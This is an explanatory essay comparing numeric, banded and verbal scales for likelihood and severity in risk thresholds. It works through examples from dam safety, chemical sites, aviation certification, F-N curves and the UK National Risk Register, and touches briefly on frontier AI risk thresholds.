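# Likelihood and severity scales for risk thresholds: numbers, ranges and words

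## What a risk threshold is, and the three ways to scale it

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how likely a harm of a given size may be before an activity must stop or become safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators apply such limits to aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rocket launches. In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in South Korea to set out thresholds for severe risks from their own models. Every risk threshold needs a scale for likelihood and a scale for severity. Each scale can use numbers (a probability of 0.002 a year, 20,000 deaths), ranges of numbers (0.1–1% a year, 10,000–100,000 deaths) or words ("unlikely", "catastrophic"). Practitioners disagree about which form to prefer, but part of the disagreement is about terminology, because the main standards use the same terms in different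 senses.

### Risk, likelihood and severity

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which safety engineers use, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Risk thresholds follow the safety definition. Koessler and colleagues point out that benefits are considered at a different stage, when somebody decides how much risk is worth accepting.

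Likelihood is the chance that something happens. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 31010 is the standard reference on risk assessment techniques, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) is a national edition with identical content. Both use "likelihood" for a chance stated in any form, from "highly likely" to a frequency per year, and "probability" for a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). The committee kept the broader word because English speakers tend to understand "probability" as a mathematical term, while speakers of many other languages do not. Statisticians give "likelihood" a separate technical meaning, which is not used here.

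Severity is the size of the harm if the event occurs, in deaths, injuries, money or some other measure. Koessler and colleagues also allow a severity scale to refer to a dangerous event one step before the harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Analysts can usually estimate the chance of such an event more easily than the chance of the deaths that might follow. But the limit is then harder to set, because it requires judging how much harm the event is likely to cause.

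A risk threshold joins the likelihood and severity scales. It is also called a "risk limit", "tolerability limit", "risk tolerance" or, in business, "risk appetite". A threshold is one of several ways to test whether a risk is acceptable. A regulator may instead ask whether a plant uses the best available technology, whether the people exposed have consented, or whether the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. These tests can also be combined. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In a scheme with two limits like these, the ALARP test typically applies to risks between them.

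### Likely per what?

A likelihood is unclear unless it specifies the event, the period and the unit of activity it refers to. IEC 31010 gives the example of a statement that the chance of a supplier failing to deliver is 5%. A reader cannot tell whether that means 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, or what period it covers. A clearer version is that in 5% of projects, one or more suppliers will fail to deliver what the project needs at some time during its life. The figure can vary with the period: in another of the standard's examples, it is 1% of projects over two months and 3% over six. Scales that use words need the same details. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, an information security handbook from the US standards institute NIST, asks assessors to state the time frame whichever kind of scale they choose.

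Differences in the unit of activity are easier to miss. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear limit, which concerns a single person's death, is one in a million per plant-year. The aviation number is a thousand times smaller, but it covers an hour rather than a year. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, its yearly probability of such a failure at the limit is 3 in a million, and a fleet of 10,000 such airliners has about a 3% chance a year of at least one. The harms also differ, because the aviation limit concerns the loss of an aircraft with everyone aboard. Ranking the two limits by strictness therefore requires converting the units and then deciding how to compare the harms.

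The event must be defined with the same care. A fire breaking out in a warehouse is more likely than a fire there killing ten people, so an assessor who combines the likelihood of the first with the severity of the second will overstate the risk. The strictness of a limit also depends on how many scenarios count towards it. For rocket launches, American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times each old one, but overall strictness hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

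The definition can also specify a geographic area. For US nuclear plants, the limit on individual risk applies to people within 1 mile, and the limit on societal risk applies to the population within 50 miles. A threshold for an increase in risk has to use the absolute increase because, as Koessler and colleagues note, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

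### Numbers, ranges and categories

Koessler and colleagues, following IEC 31010, sort scales into three forms. A quantitative scale uses numeric values, such as a probability or a count of deaths. A semi-quantitative scale uses numeric ranges, or bands, such as 1–5% or 10,000–100,000 fatalities. A qualitative scale uses categories without numbers, such as "likely" or "severe". The form depends on how the levels are defined, so a scale that defines "unlikely" as 0.1–1% a year is semi-quantitative, even though its bands have words as names.

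IEC 31010 alone uses "semi-quantitative", the middle term, in three ways. It can mean that one of the two scales is numeric and the other is a rating, that the scale has bands with numeric limits, or that someone has assigned numbers to purely verbal steps, as when "rare" becomes 1 and "almost certain" becomes 5. Assessors commonly combine scores of this third kind by a formula, such as multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. NIST uses the term for this kind of scale, defining semi-quantitative assessment by "bins, scales, or representative numbers" whose values do not carry over to other contexts. Its sample bins (0–15, 16–35, 36–70 and so on) are ranges of scores, not probabilities, so a score of 36 does not mean a 36% chance. From here on, "semi-quantitative" refers only to bands whose limits are real quantities, such as a percentage per year or a number of deaths.

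Points form an ordinal scale, while quantities form a ratio scale. An ordinal scale gives an order but not the distances between steps. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, so the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second and the runner-up may have beaten the third by an hour. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, so 20,000 deaths is twice 10,000. Arithmetic that works on a ratio scale can mislead on an ordinal one. Suppose hazard A scores 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and hazard B scores 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 3, so A looks worse. Relabelling the severity steps 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order the same. But A still scores 4 and B now scores 10, so B looks worse although neither hazard has changed.

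IEC 31010 advises against mathematical operations on ordinal scales in general, but it also describes "risk indices", which combine ordinal scores with an equation. It recommends checking any such index against a system that analysts already understand well.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% is one order of magnitude above 0.1% and two above 0.01%. Each band on a scale is usually ten times as wide as the one before, because the probabilities and death tolls that assessors deal with span enormous ranges. Five bands that start at 10 deaths and widen tenfold each time reach a million, whereas five bands of equal width over the same range would put everything from 10 to about 200,000 deaths in the first band.

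Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, summed over the possible outcomes:

$$E = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

If a factory has a 10% chance each year of an accident that kills one person and a 1% chance of an accident that kills twenty, its expected harm is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 deaths a year. A risk threshold may be a single limit on expected harm, or several pairs of likelihood and severity, with a lower permitted frequency for larger death tolls. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators concerned with fatalities mostly use such pairs, which can be drawn as lines on a graph of frequency against number of deaths (an F-N curve).

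### One hazard on three scales

An imaginary dam stands above a large town. Engineers estimate a 0.2% chance in any year that it fails and kills 20,000 people. For simplicity, this is the only way the dam can do harm.

| Form | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0.2% a year | 20,000 deaths | 40 deaths a year |
| Semi-quantitative | 0.1–1% a year | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 10 to 1,000 deaths a year |
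| Qualitative | "unlikely" | "catastrophic" | no figure |

An analyst can use the numbers in calculations. The expected harm is 0.002 × 20,000 = 40 deaths a year. A new spillway that halves the probability of failure would prevent an expected 20 deaths a year, which the owner can weigh against its cost. Ten such dams would have a combined expected harm of 400 deaths a year. But a figure of 0.2% could come from a long record of similar dams or from a quick guess, and it looks the same either way unless the engineers attach a range or a distribution to it.

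The single figure of 40 also leaves out how the deaths are spread over time. On average, this dam kills nobody in 499 years out of 500. A road network that kills 40 people every year has the same expected harm but is very different to live with. IEC 31010 warns that multiplying likelihood by consequence loses this information. That is a reason to keep both numbers beside the product, but not a reason to avoid using numbers.

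With bands, the dam's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year to 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. The range is hundredfold because each of the two bands spans a factor of ten. Bands still show the rough size of both quantities, and they are easier to defend, since engineers who could not justify 0.2% over 0.4% may be quite sure of 0.1–1%. But they hide finer differences. A second dam with a 0.9% chance of killing 90,000 people has an expected harm of 810 deaths a year, about twenty times that of the first, yet it falls in the same pair of bands. Repairs that lower a dam's chance of failure from 0.8% to 0.2% also leave it in the same band.

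Whoever designed the scale set the limits of each band before anyone looked at the dam, so a band doesn't show how uncertain the engineers are. Their uncertainty might run from 0.05% to 0.8%, across two bands, but a form that lets them tick only one box can't record that range.

IEC 31010 also says that assessors cannot directly aggregate semi-quantitative measures. This is right for points but seems stricter than necessary for bands with numeric limits, because adding the limits gives a valid range, though rarely a very useful one. For example, ten dams in these bands have a combined expected harm of between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year.

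Words such as "unlikely" and "catastrophic" only rank risks. They place the dam's failure below "possible" in likelihood and above "severe" in severity, but they don't specify by how much, and they can't be multiplied together. The scale also has no rule for deciding whether ten unlikely catastrophes together make one likely. However, words can describe harms that are hard to count. In the sample severity scale in IEC 31010, the top step is "multiple fatalities" under health and safety, and irreversible significant harm with "community outrage" under environment and community. A category can also have a partial anchor. For example, the top step of the sample likelihood scale means that the event is "expected to occur within weeks", which is much more specific than "likely" but isn't a probability. Assessors usually show both kinds of category in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one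 side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell.

### The form of the estimate and the form of the limit

So far we have only an estimate of the dam's risk. Whether the dam may keep operating depends on a threshold, which need not take the same form as the estimate.

Suppose the owner's policy is to proceed only if the risk is low, and the engineers estimate a 0.2% yearly chance of a failure that would kill 20,000 people. Even with an estimate this precise, somebody must decide whether those numbers count as "low", probably at a meeting where everyone already knows which answer would close the dam. Suppose instead that the law forbids any dam with more than a 0.5% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people or more, and the engineers report that failure is "unlikely". Somebody must turn that word into a number before the limit can be applied, and whether the law allows the dam depends on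 the number they choose.

Bands fall between single numbers and words. If the limit is 0.5%, a reported band of "0.1–1%" is inconclusive, even when the underlying estimate is 0.2% and would have passed. If the limit is 1%, the same band passes. To compare banded estimates with a numeric limit, a designer therefore has to put the edge of a band exactly at the limit. IEC 31010 states the general rule that the form of an assessment's output should be compatible with the criteria, so numeric criteria call for numeric analysis. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds expressed in words appear to be very uncommon in regulation. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which limit what a model can do and serve as a proxy for risk.

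People who defend numbers, ranges or words disagree on five questions, and the dam example raises all of them. Do two engineers who write "unlikely" have the same probability in mind? How much does an owner of many dams lose by putting every estimate into a range? Can anyone estimate the probability of an event so rare that it has never happened? Can one severity scale cover 20,000 deaths, a poisoned river and a ruined regional economy? And when an estimate exceeds the limit, which form makes it hardest for the owner to carry on anyway?

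## The case for probabilities and counts

People who want numerical thresholds mainly point to what analysts can do with numbers. An analyst can multiply probabilities along a chain of causes and add expected deaths across hazards. A regulator can divide a total among many operators, and anyone can compare an estimated accident rate with the accidents that happen. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts this with qualitative assessment, which generally ends in an adjective ("small") or a comparison with some other risk.

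### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the numerical approach a simple and influential form. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the whole list:

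$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Take an imaginary chemical site beside a housing estate, with three possible accidents.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths | Yearly frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 in 200 | 1 | 0.00555 |
| Large fire | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 0.00055 |
| Explosion | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 0.00005 |

The last column sums the frequencies from the bottom row up. Plotting these totals against the number of deaths gives the site's F-N curve, an example of what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Each accident contributes 0.005 expected deaths a year, so the site's expected harm is 0.015 deaths a year.

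Kaplan and Garrick define risk as "probability and consequence", not probability times consequence, because a product such as 0.015 makes the small fire and the explosion look like the same risk. The case for numbers therefore doesn't depend on reducing risk to an average.

Kaplan and Garrick also answer the complaint that a precise figure hides ignorance. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An engineer can then attach probabilities to a frequency. For example, she might be 50% confident that the explosion happens no more than once in 20,000 years and 90% confident that it happens no more than once in 5,000 years. Doing this for every scenario produces a family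 of curves, one for each level of confidence. Some people object that there is too little data to use probability, but Kaplan and Garrick reply that the purpose of probability is to handle a lack of data.

Bayes' theorem gives a fixed rule for updating these probabilities when new evidence arrives. One of their examples is the rate at which a power plant's turbine trips, or shuts itself down. Suppose the record of similar plants suggests that a plant is equally likely to be a good one, averaging one trip in ten years, or a poor one, averaging one trip in two years. If five years then pass without a trip, the probability that the plant is a good one rises from 50% to 88%, because a good plant has a 61% chance of such a run and a poor plant has an 8% chance. Someone who had only called a trip "unlikely" would have no rule for how much to revise that description after five years without one.

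The obvious weakness is that nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category and estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. But a few decades without such an event are weak evidence about accidents that might happen once in 10,000 years. Looking back on the field, Garrick still considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism.

### Multiplying, adding and checking

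Engineers call the practical version of this method probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident down into the failures that would have to coincide and estimate each one separately. If a reactor loses cooling only when two pumps fail together, and each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If a flood also disabled both pumps once in 100,000 demands, the chance would be about eleven times as high. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on certifying aircraft systems, warns that failures may not be independent in practice and recommends separate studies to look for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluid or a maintenance error.

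An analyst can also follow the chain backwards, from a limit on harm to a limit on an earlier event. Dutch flood policy is a good example, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook from Delft University of Technology, works through. The limit on one person's risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000 a year. If one in ten people in a flooded area would die, the area may flood no more than once in 10,000 years:

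$$P(\text{flood}) \le \frac{0.00001}{0.1} = 0.0001 \text{ a year}$$

A dyke engineer can design to the second number without considering deaths. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers work backward in a similar way, using models of the paths to harm to find the capabilities at which estimated risk would exceed a risk threshold.

Adding up probabilities shows when many small risks make a large one. In an example from TU Delft, a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing somebody through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. With 10 million it is 100, although each owner faces the same risk as before.

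Numbers can also be compared with accident records. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 policy statement of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk of death a worker should normally face. It also gives the actual rates for 1999/2000, which were 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. The limit was therefore far above the rates in even dangerous industries. HSE also commissioned F-N curves built from recorded accidents, which *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses to compare rail with road and air between 1967 and 2001.

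Comparisons like these can mislead when an average hides a group at much higher risk. Across the whole British population, the risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, which is below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But the risk was much higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. Collecting a separate figure for those tenants would have shown the problem.

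### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known numerical limit in engineering came from dividing a budget. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority developed it around the certification of Concorde, in these steps:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. The authority roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to other causes. It therefore wanted fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours from systems.
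3. Checking that every possible failure together stayed below that total turned out to be impractical. The authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share.

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The limit for each failure condition is therefore one in a billion per flight hour, and the limit for all 100 together is one in 10 million. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could thus have an annual risk of up to 3 in 10,000 from its systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats this division for electric air taxis, and European regulators planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to those aircraft over congested areas.

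Nobody measured the 10% or the 100 precisely, but readers can easily use the derivation to work out the effect of an error in either. For example, an aircraft with 200 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have twice the intended total. A critic could not do this calculation if the limit had started as the words "extremely improbable".

American law uses the words "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure is in non-binding guidance, which ties each legal term to both a description and a range of probabilities. The edition of 30 August 2024 (AC 25.1309-1B) replaced the 1988 edition that Koessler and colleagues cite. It added a separate "hazardous" class but kept the one-in-a-billion figure.

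| Severity of the failure condition | Highest permitted likelihood | What the term means for the aircraft type | Upper end, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Remote | Not in the life of each aircraft, but several times across a number of them | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million |
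| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion |

The word "about" in these limits is also defined. For the two rarest classes, a calculated result can pass if it is within a factor of three of the limit, and sometimes a larger gap is allowed. Severity is still described in words, with only a rough numerical guide. A catastrophe means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, so the limit is the same for a business jet and an airliner with 400 people aboard.

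The descriptions and the numbers are also inconsistent for large fleets. If 500 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 45 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has a 4% to 5% chance of occurring, which fits "never" reasonably well. A fleet of 10,000 would fly 900 million hours, and the same failure would more likely than not happen at least once. The FAA asks manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the life of the whole fleet, so for a very common aircraft the words are stricter than the number.

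Meeting the number is not enough for a design to pass. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and it forbids designs in which any single failure, however improbable, causes a catastrophe. Some equipment is exempt from the probability rule. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating the chance that a slide or an exit light fails when people need it, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It is also unclear whether anyone can verify a figure as small as one in a billion. The FAA defends the number on the grounds that aircraft designed to it, together with the other rules, have had an acceptable safety record.

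### Limits for accidents that kill many people

The aviation limit is the same for every catastrophe, whereas an F-N limit allows fewer accidents as the death toll rises. HSE proposed one point on such a limit for major industrial sites: an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a decision about the cluster of refineries and chemical works on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed studies of the risk there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

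The explosion at the imaginary chemical site, at 1 in 20,000 a year, would pass. But a single point covers only one size of accident, and extending it to others requires a slope. F-N graphs have logarithmic scales, on which a limit of this form is a straight line:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. When α = 1, the line has a slope of −1 and accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer; when α = 2, the slope is −2 and they must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft gives a line with α = 2 and C = 0.001 for Dutch industrial sites.

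| Deaths, at least | HSE's point, extended at slope −1 | HSE's point, extended at slope −2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 50 a year | 1 in 25,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than HSE's point. But HSE's figure marks the edge of what is intolerable, while Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and must give reasons for a decision on either side of it. The table also shows that a steeper line isn't stricter everywhere. If the British limit is made steeper but still passes through its point at 50 deaths, it becomes ten times stricter for 500 deaths and ten times more lenient for 5.

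A slope of −1 is neutral about accident size because it holds F × N constant. A slope of −2 reflects aversion to large accidents, so a hundred deaths in one explosion count for more than a hundred in separate accidents. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, defends steep lines by arguing that they favour designs with less potential for a large disaster.

Slope −2 can also follow from a limit on how much the national death toll varies. TU Delft reports a Dutch proposal to cap the expected yearly deaths from an activity plus three times their standard deviation (a measure of how far the toll swings from year to year). Suppose the cap is 3, and 1,000 independent sites each have a probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation is then approximately the square root of 1,000 × p × n². For large accidents it outweighs the expected deaths, and the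 cap becomes:

$$3\sqrt{1000\,p\,n^2} \le 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{0.001}{n^2}$$

The square in the Dutch line comes from the standard deviation, which grows with the size of the accident even when the expected number of deaths stays the same.

Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, expresses the aversion implied by a slope of −2 in money. If preventing one death in a single-death accident is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 makes each death in a 100-death accident worth 700 million, and each death in a 1,000-death accident 7 billion. The aversion adds nearly 7 trillion francs to the value of avoiding the 1,000-death accident. With a slope of −3 it would add about 7,000 trillion, when the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends estimating the wider consequences of large accidents directly, which seems right if those consequences are the reason for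 the aversion. Someone who thinks a town's destruction is worse than the sum of its deaths could still defend a steep line, but would have to accept the values it implies.

### The region between two limits

In schemes with two limits, the ALARP test applies to the region between them. The usual model is HSE's pair of limits for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For workers, HSE uses the same lower limit but a higher upper limit. The same scheme works for large accidents, with two F-N lines instead of two numbers.

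Koessler and colleagues give the British nuclear limits "per plant-year". HSE, which proposed the upper limits in its document on nuclear power stations, states them as an individual's yearly risk of death, so the unit should probably be a person-year. The two units can permit very different numbers of deaths. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in a year, each is at the limit and the expected toll is one death a year. If 1 in 10,000 were instead the permitted yearly chance that the plant kills anybody, a fatal accident would be expected once every 10,000 years.

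Within the middle region, the duty to reduce risk becomes lighter as the risk falls. According to Risktec, an operator may leave a risk near the top of the region in place only if reducing it is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, while near the bottom the cost need only exceed the improvement.

Suppose the chemical site could install a water curtain that halves the frequency of all three accidents for 20 years. It would prevent 0.0075 × 20 = 0.15 expected deaths. If the regulator values the prevention of a death at £2 million, the curtain is worth £300,000. At a price of £450,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A regulator applying a test of gross disproportion would probably still require it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The regulator would not require it at £30 million, which is 100 times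 the benefit.

The middle region also partly answers an objection from Kaplan and Garrick, who favour expressing risk in numbers but argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, a sensible person takes a risk only for some benefit, and refuses even a small risk if the same benefit is available more safely. The choice should therefore be the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, which a fixed limit on risk alone does not identify. Someone could accept all their arguments for numbers and still reject numerical thresholds.

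HSE's upper limit on risk starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Weighing costs against benefits alone would set no limit, so it could allow a few people to face very high risks if enough others gained. Below the limit, costs and benefits are the main consideration. HSE concedes that the limit for individuals rarely decides anything in practice, because risks that high usually cause a public outcry first. It also describes its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense.

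There was also a democratic argument for publishing the figures. When HSE first wrote about the tolerability of nuclear risks, many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. Others openly said that the public preferred to believe there was no risk. HSE answered that many people were already worried about nuclear power and other industrial risks, and ought to have an accurate account of those risks.

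### Evans and Verlander's objection

A site passes an F-N limit if its curve stays below the line everywhere, so only the point closest to the line affects the result. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that this rule leads to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. They preferred to minimise expected disutility, or the average harm from accidents.

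The chemical site with three possible accidents shows why the judgements can look unreasonable. If HSE's point is extended at slope −1, the limit is 0.01/N. A site whose only possible accident always kills ten people could then have that accident once in 1,000 years and still meet the limit, with an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. The chemical site's expected harm is 50% higher, at 0.015 deaths a year, but its curve never rises above 56% of the limit because the harm is spread over several sizes of accident.

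Høj considers the extreme case, a curve that touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over every N, so this curve has an expected harm of 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. That is 7.5 times the expected harm of a single-accident site that is equally tolerable under the same line.

The inconsistency appears when an assessor combines two sites. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, measure how close a site is to its limit C(n) by the highest ratio between curve and line:

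$$v = \max_n \frac{F(n)}{C(n)}$$

A site with v = 1 is just tolerable. In their example each site has a limit of 1/n. One has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and the other an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Both have v = 1. Counted as one system, they should have twice the limit, 2/n, and should again come out as just tolerable. But accidents that kill at least 10 people now happen 0.11 times a year, and those that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year, so:

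$$v = \max\left(\frac{0.11 \times 10}{2},\ \frac{0.01 \times 100}{2}\right) = 0.55$$

The two sites together appear to use little more than half of their allowance. If both accidents become 50% more frequent, each site has v = 1.5 and is intolerable, but the combined system has v = 0.825 and passes. A limit on expected harm doesn't have this problem. If each site may cause one expected death a year, the original pair causes two, which equals their joint limit. The more dangerous pair causes three and fails whether the sites are judged separately or together.

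Defenders of F-N limits mostly reply that the limits are useful in practice. HSE admits they have drawbacks but finds them helpful "if used sensibly", and Risktec takes the same view. HSE's criterion also applies to a single major industrial activity, so an operator can't merge two sites on paper whenever that would help. This makes the inconsistency less harmful but doesn't remove it, because somebody must still decide where one activity ends and the next begins.

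Another possible reply is that average harm ignores the special badness of large accidents. That is true of a plain count of deaths but not of disutility in general. Høj shows that a slope of −2 corresponds to weighting an accident by the square of its deaths. A regulator could apply that weight openly and add up the results:

$$\sum_i f_i \, n_i^2$$

For the chemical site, the small fire contributes 0.005 to the total, the large fire 0.05 and the explosion 0.5. The explosion makes up most of the total, as someone averse to disasters would want, and the totals for two sites can be added together. Aversion to large accidents is therefore no reason to prefer an F-N line.

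A better reason is that a limit on a total allows trade-offs that a regulator may want to forbid. With a cap of 0.015 expected deaths a year, the chemical site could eliminate its small fires and then let the explosion become twice as frequent. An F-N line caps the frequency of large accidents whatever the operator does about small ones. A regulator that wants this protection can set an F-N line alongside a limit on expected harm, provided it fixes each site's boundaries before anyone calculates the risk.

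## The case for numeric ranges

Being able to calculate with numbers is only useful if somebody can supply them. Aircraft manufacturers have decades of failure records, but nobody has records for an unknown virus or a new kind of software. For these events, a range such as 0.1–1% is easier to defend than a single figure, and an analyst can still multiply it by a death toll.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors of AI systems to place each likelihood and severity in a coarse band, such as an order of magnitude. They argue that bands make difficult estimates more tractable and reduce the false precision of an exact probability for an unprecedented event. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give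 only a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear line.

### Agreeing on a band

Experts who disagree about a number may still agree on a band. If one says 2% and another says 4%, both can accept 1–5%. How often this works depends on the width of the bands. Suppose two estimates differ by a factor of k, each band spans a factor of r, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If k is smaller than r, the chance that both estimates land in the same band is:

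$$1 - \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

| The experts differ by | Fivefold bands | Tenfold bands | Hundredfold bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 57% | 70% | 85% |
| A factor of 3 | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| A factor of 5 | 0% | 30% | 65% |

Some of this agreement is artificial. If two ranges meet at 1%, experts who estimate 1.1% and 4.9% can fall in the same range and count as agreeing, while experts who estimate 0.9% and 1.1% count as disagreeing, even though their estimates are much closer.

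A band that hides a disagreement between experts does no harm if the decision would be the same at 2% and at 4%. If the decision would be different, the experts need to find out why they disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique, in which experts compare their estimates and revise them. They also want a written record of the evidence, the assumptions, and how far the result would move if a critical assumption changed. But the procedure and the record would work just as well with single numbers. The better argument for bands is that they save experts from arguing about differences that wouldn't change the decision.

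### The UK's National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of the British government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, from July 2026, has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, including floods, cyber attacks and pandemics. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

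The 2025 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* gives five bands for deaths: 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000. The 2026 edition seems to keep these bands, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate", the third level, means up to 200 deaths.

Both scales rise fivefold. The edges of the likelihood bands are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, and the upper ends of the fatality bands are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000. Multiplying the edges gives the range of expected deaths in each cell of the matrix, over the period that the likelihood covers. (The table treats 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 as the shared edges of neighbouring bands.)

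| Likelihood | Level 1: 1–8 deaths | Level 2: 9–40 | Level 3: 41–200 | Level 4: 201–1,000 | Level 5: over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5: over 25% | 0.25–8 | 2–40 | 10–200 | 50–1,000 | over 250 |
| Level 4: 5–25% | 0.05–2 | 0.4–10 | 2–50 | 10–250 | over 50 |
| Level 3: 1–5% | 0.01–0.4 | 0.08–2 | 0.4–10 | 2–50 | over 10 |
| Level 2: 0.2–1% | 0.002–0.08 | 0.016–0.4 | 0.08–2 | 0.4–10 | over 2 |
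| Level 1: under 0.2% | up to 0.016 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.4 | up to 2 | no limits |

The middle cell runs from 1% × 40 = 0.4 expected deaths to 5% × 200 = 10, a factor of 25. According to the 2025 register, a risk at likelihood level 3 is approximately five times more likely than one at level 2. This holds for typical risks in the two bands, but the ratio between two particular risks can be anywhere from just over 1 to 25.

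The bands still separate risks that words would lump together. For malicious risks, the British government uses the PHIA yardstick, a standard list of likelihood phrases for intelligence analysts, in which "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%. The register splits that range into three levels, so it distinguishes a 0.1% chance of an attack from a 4% chance.

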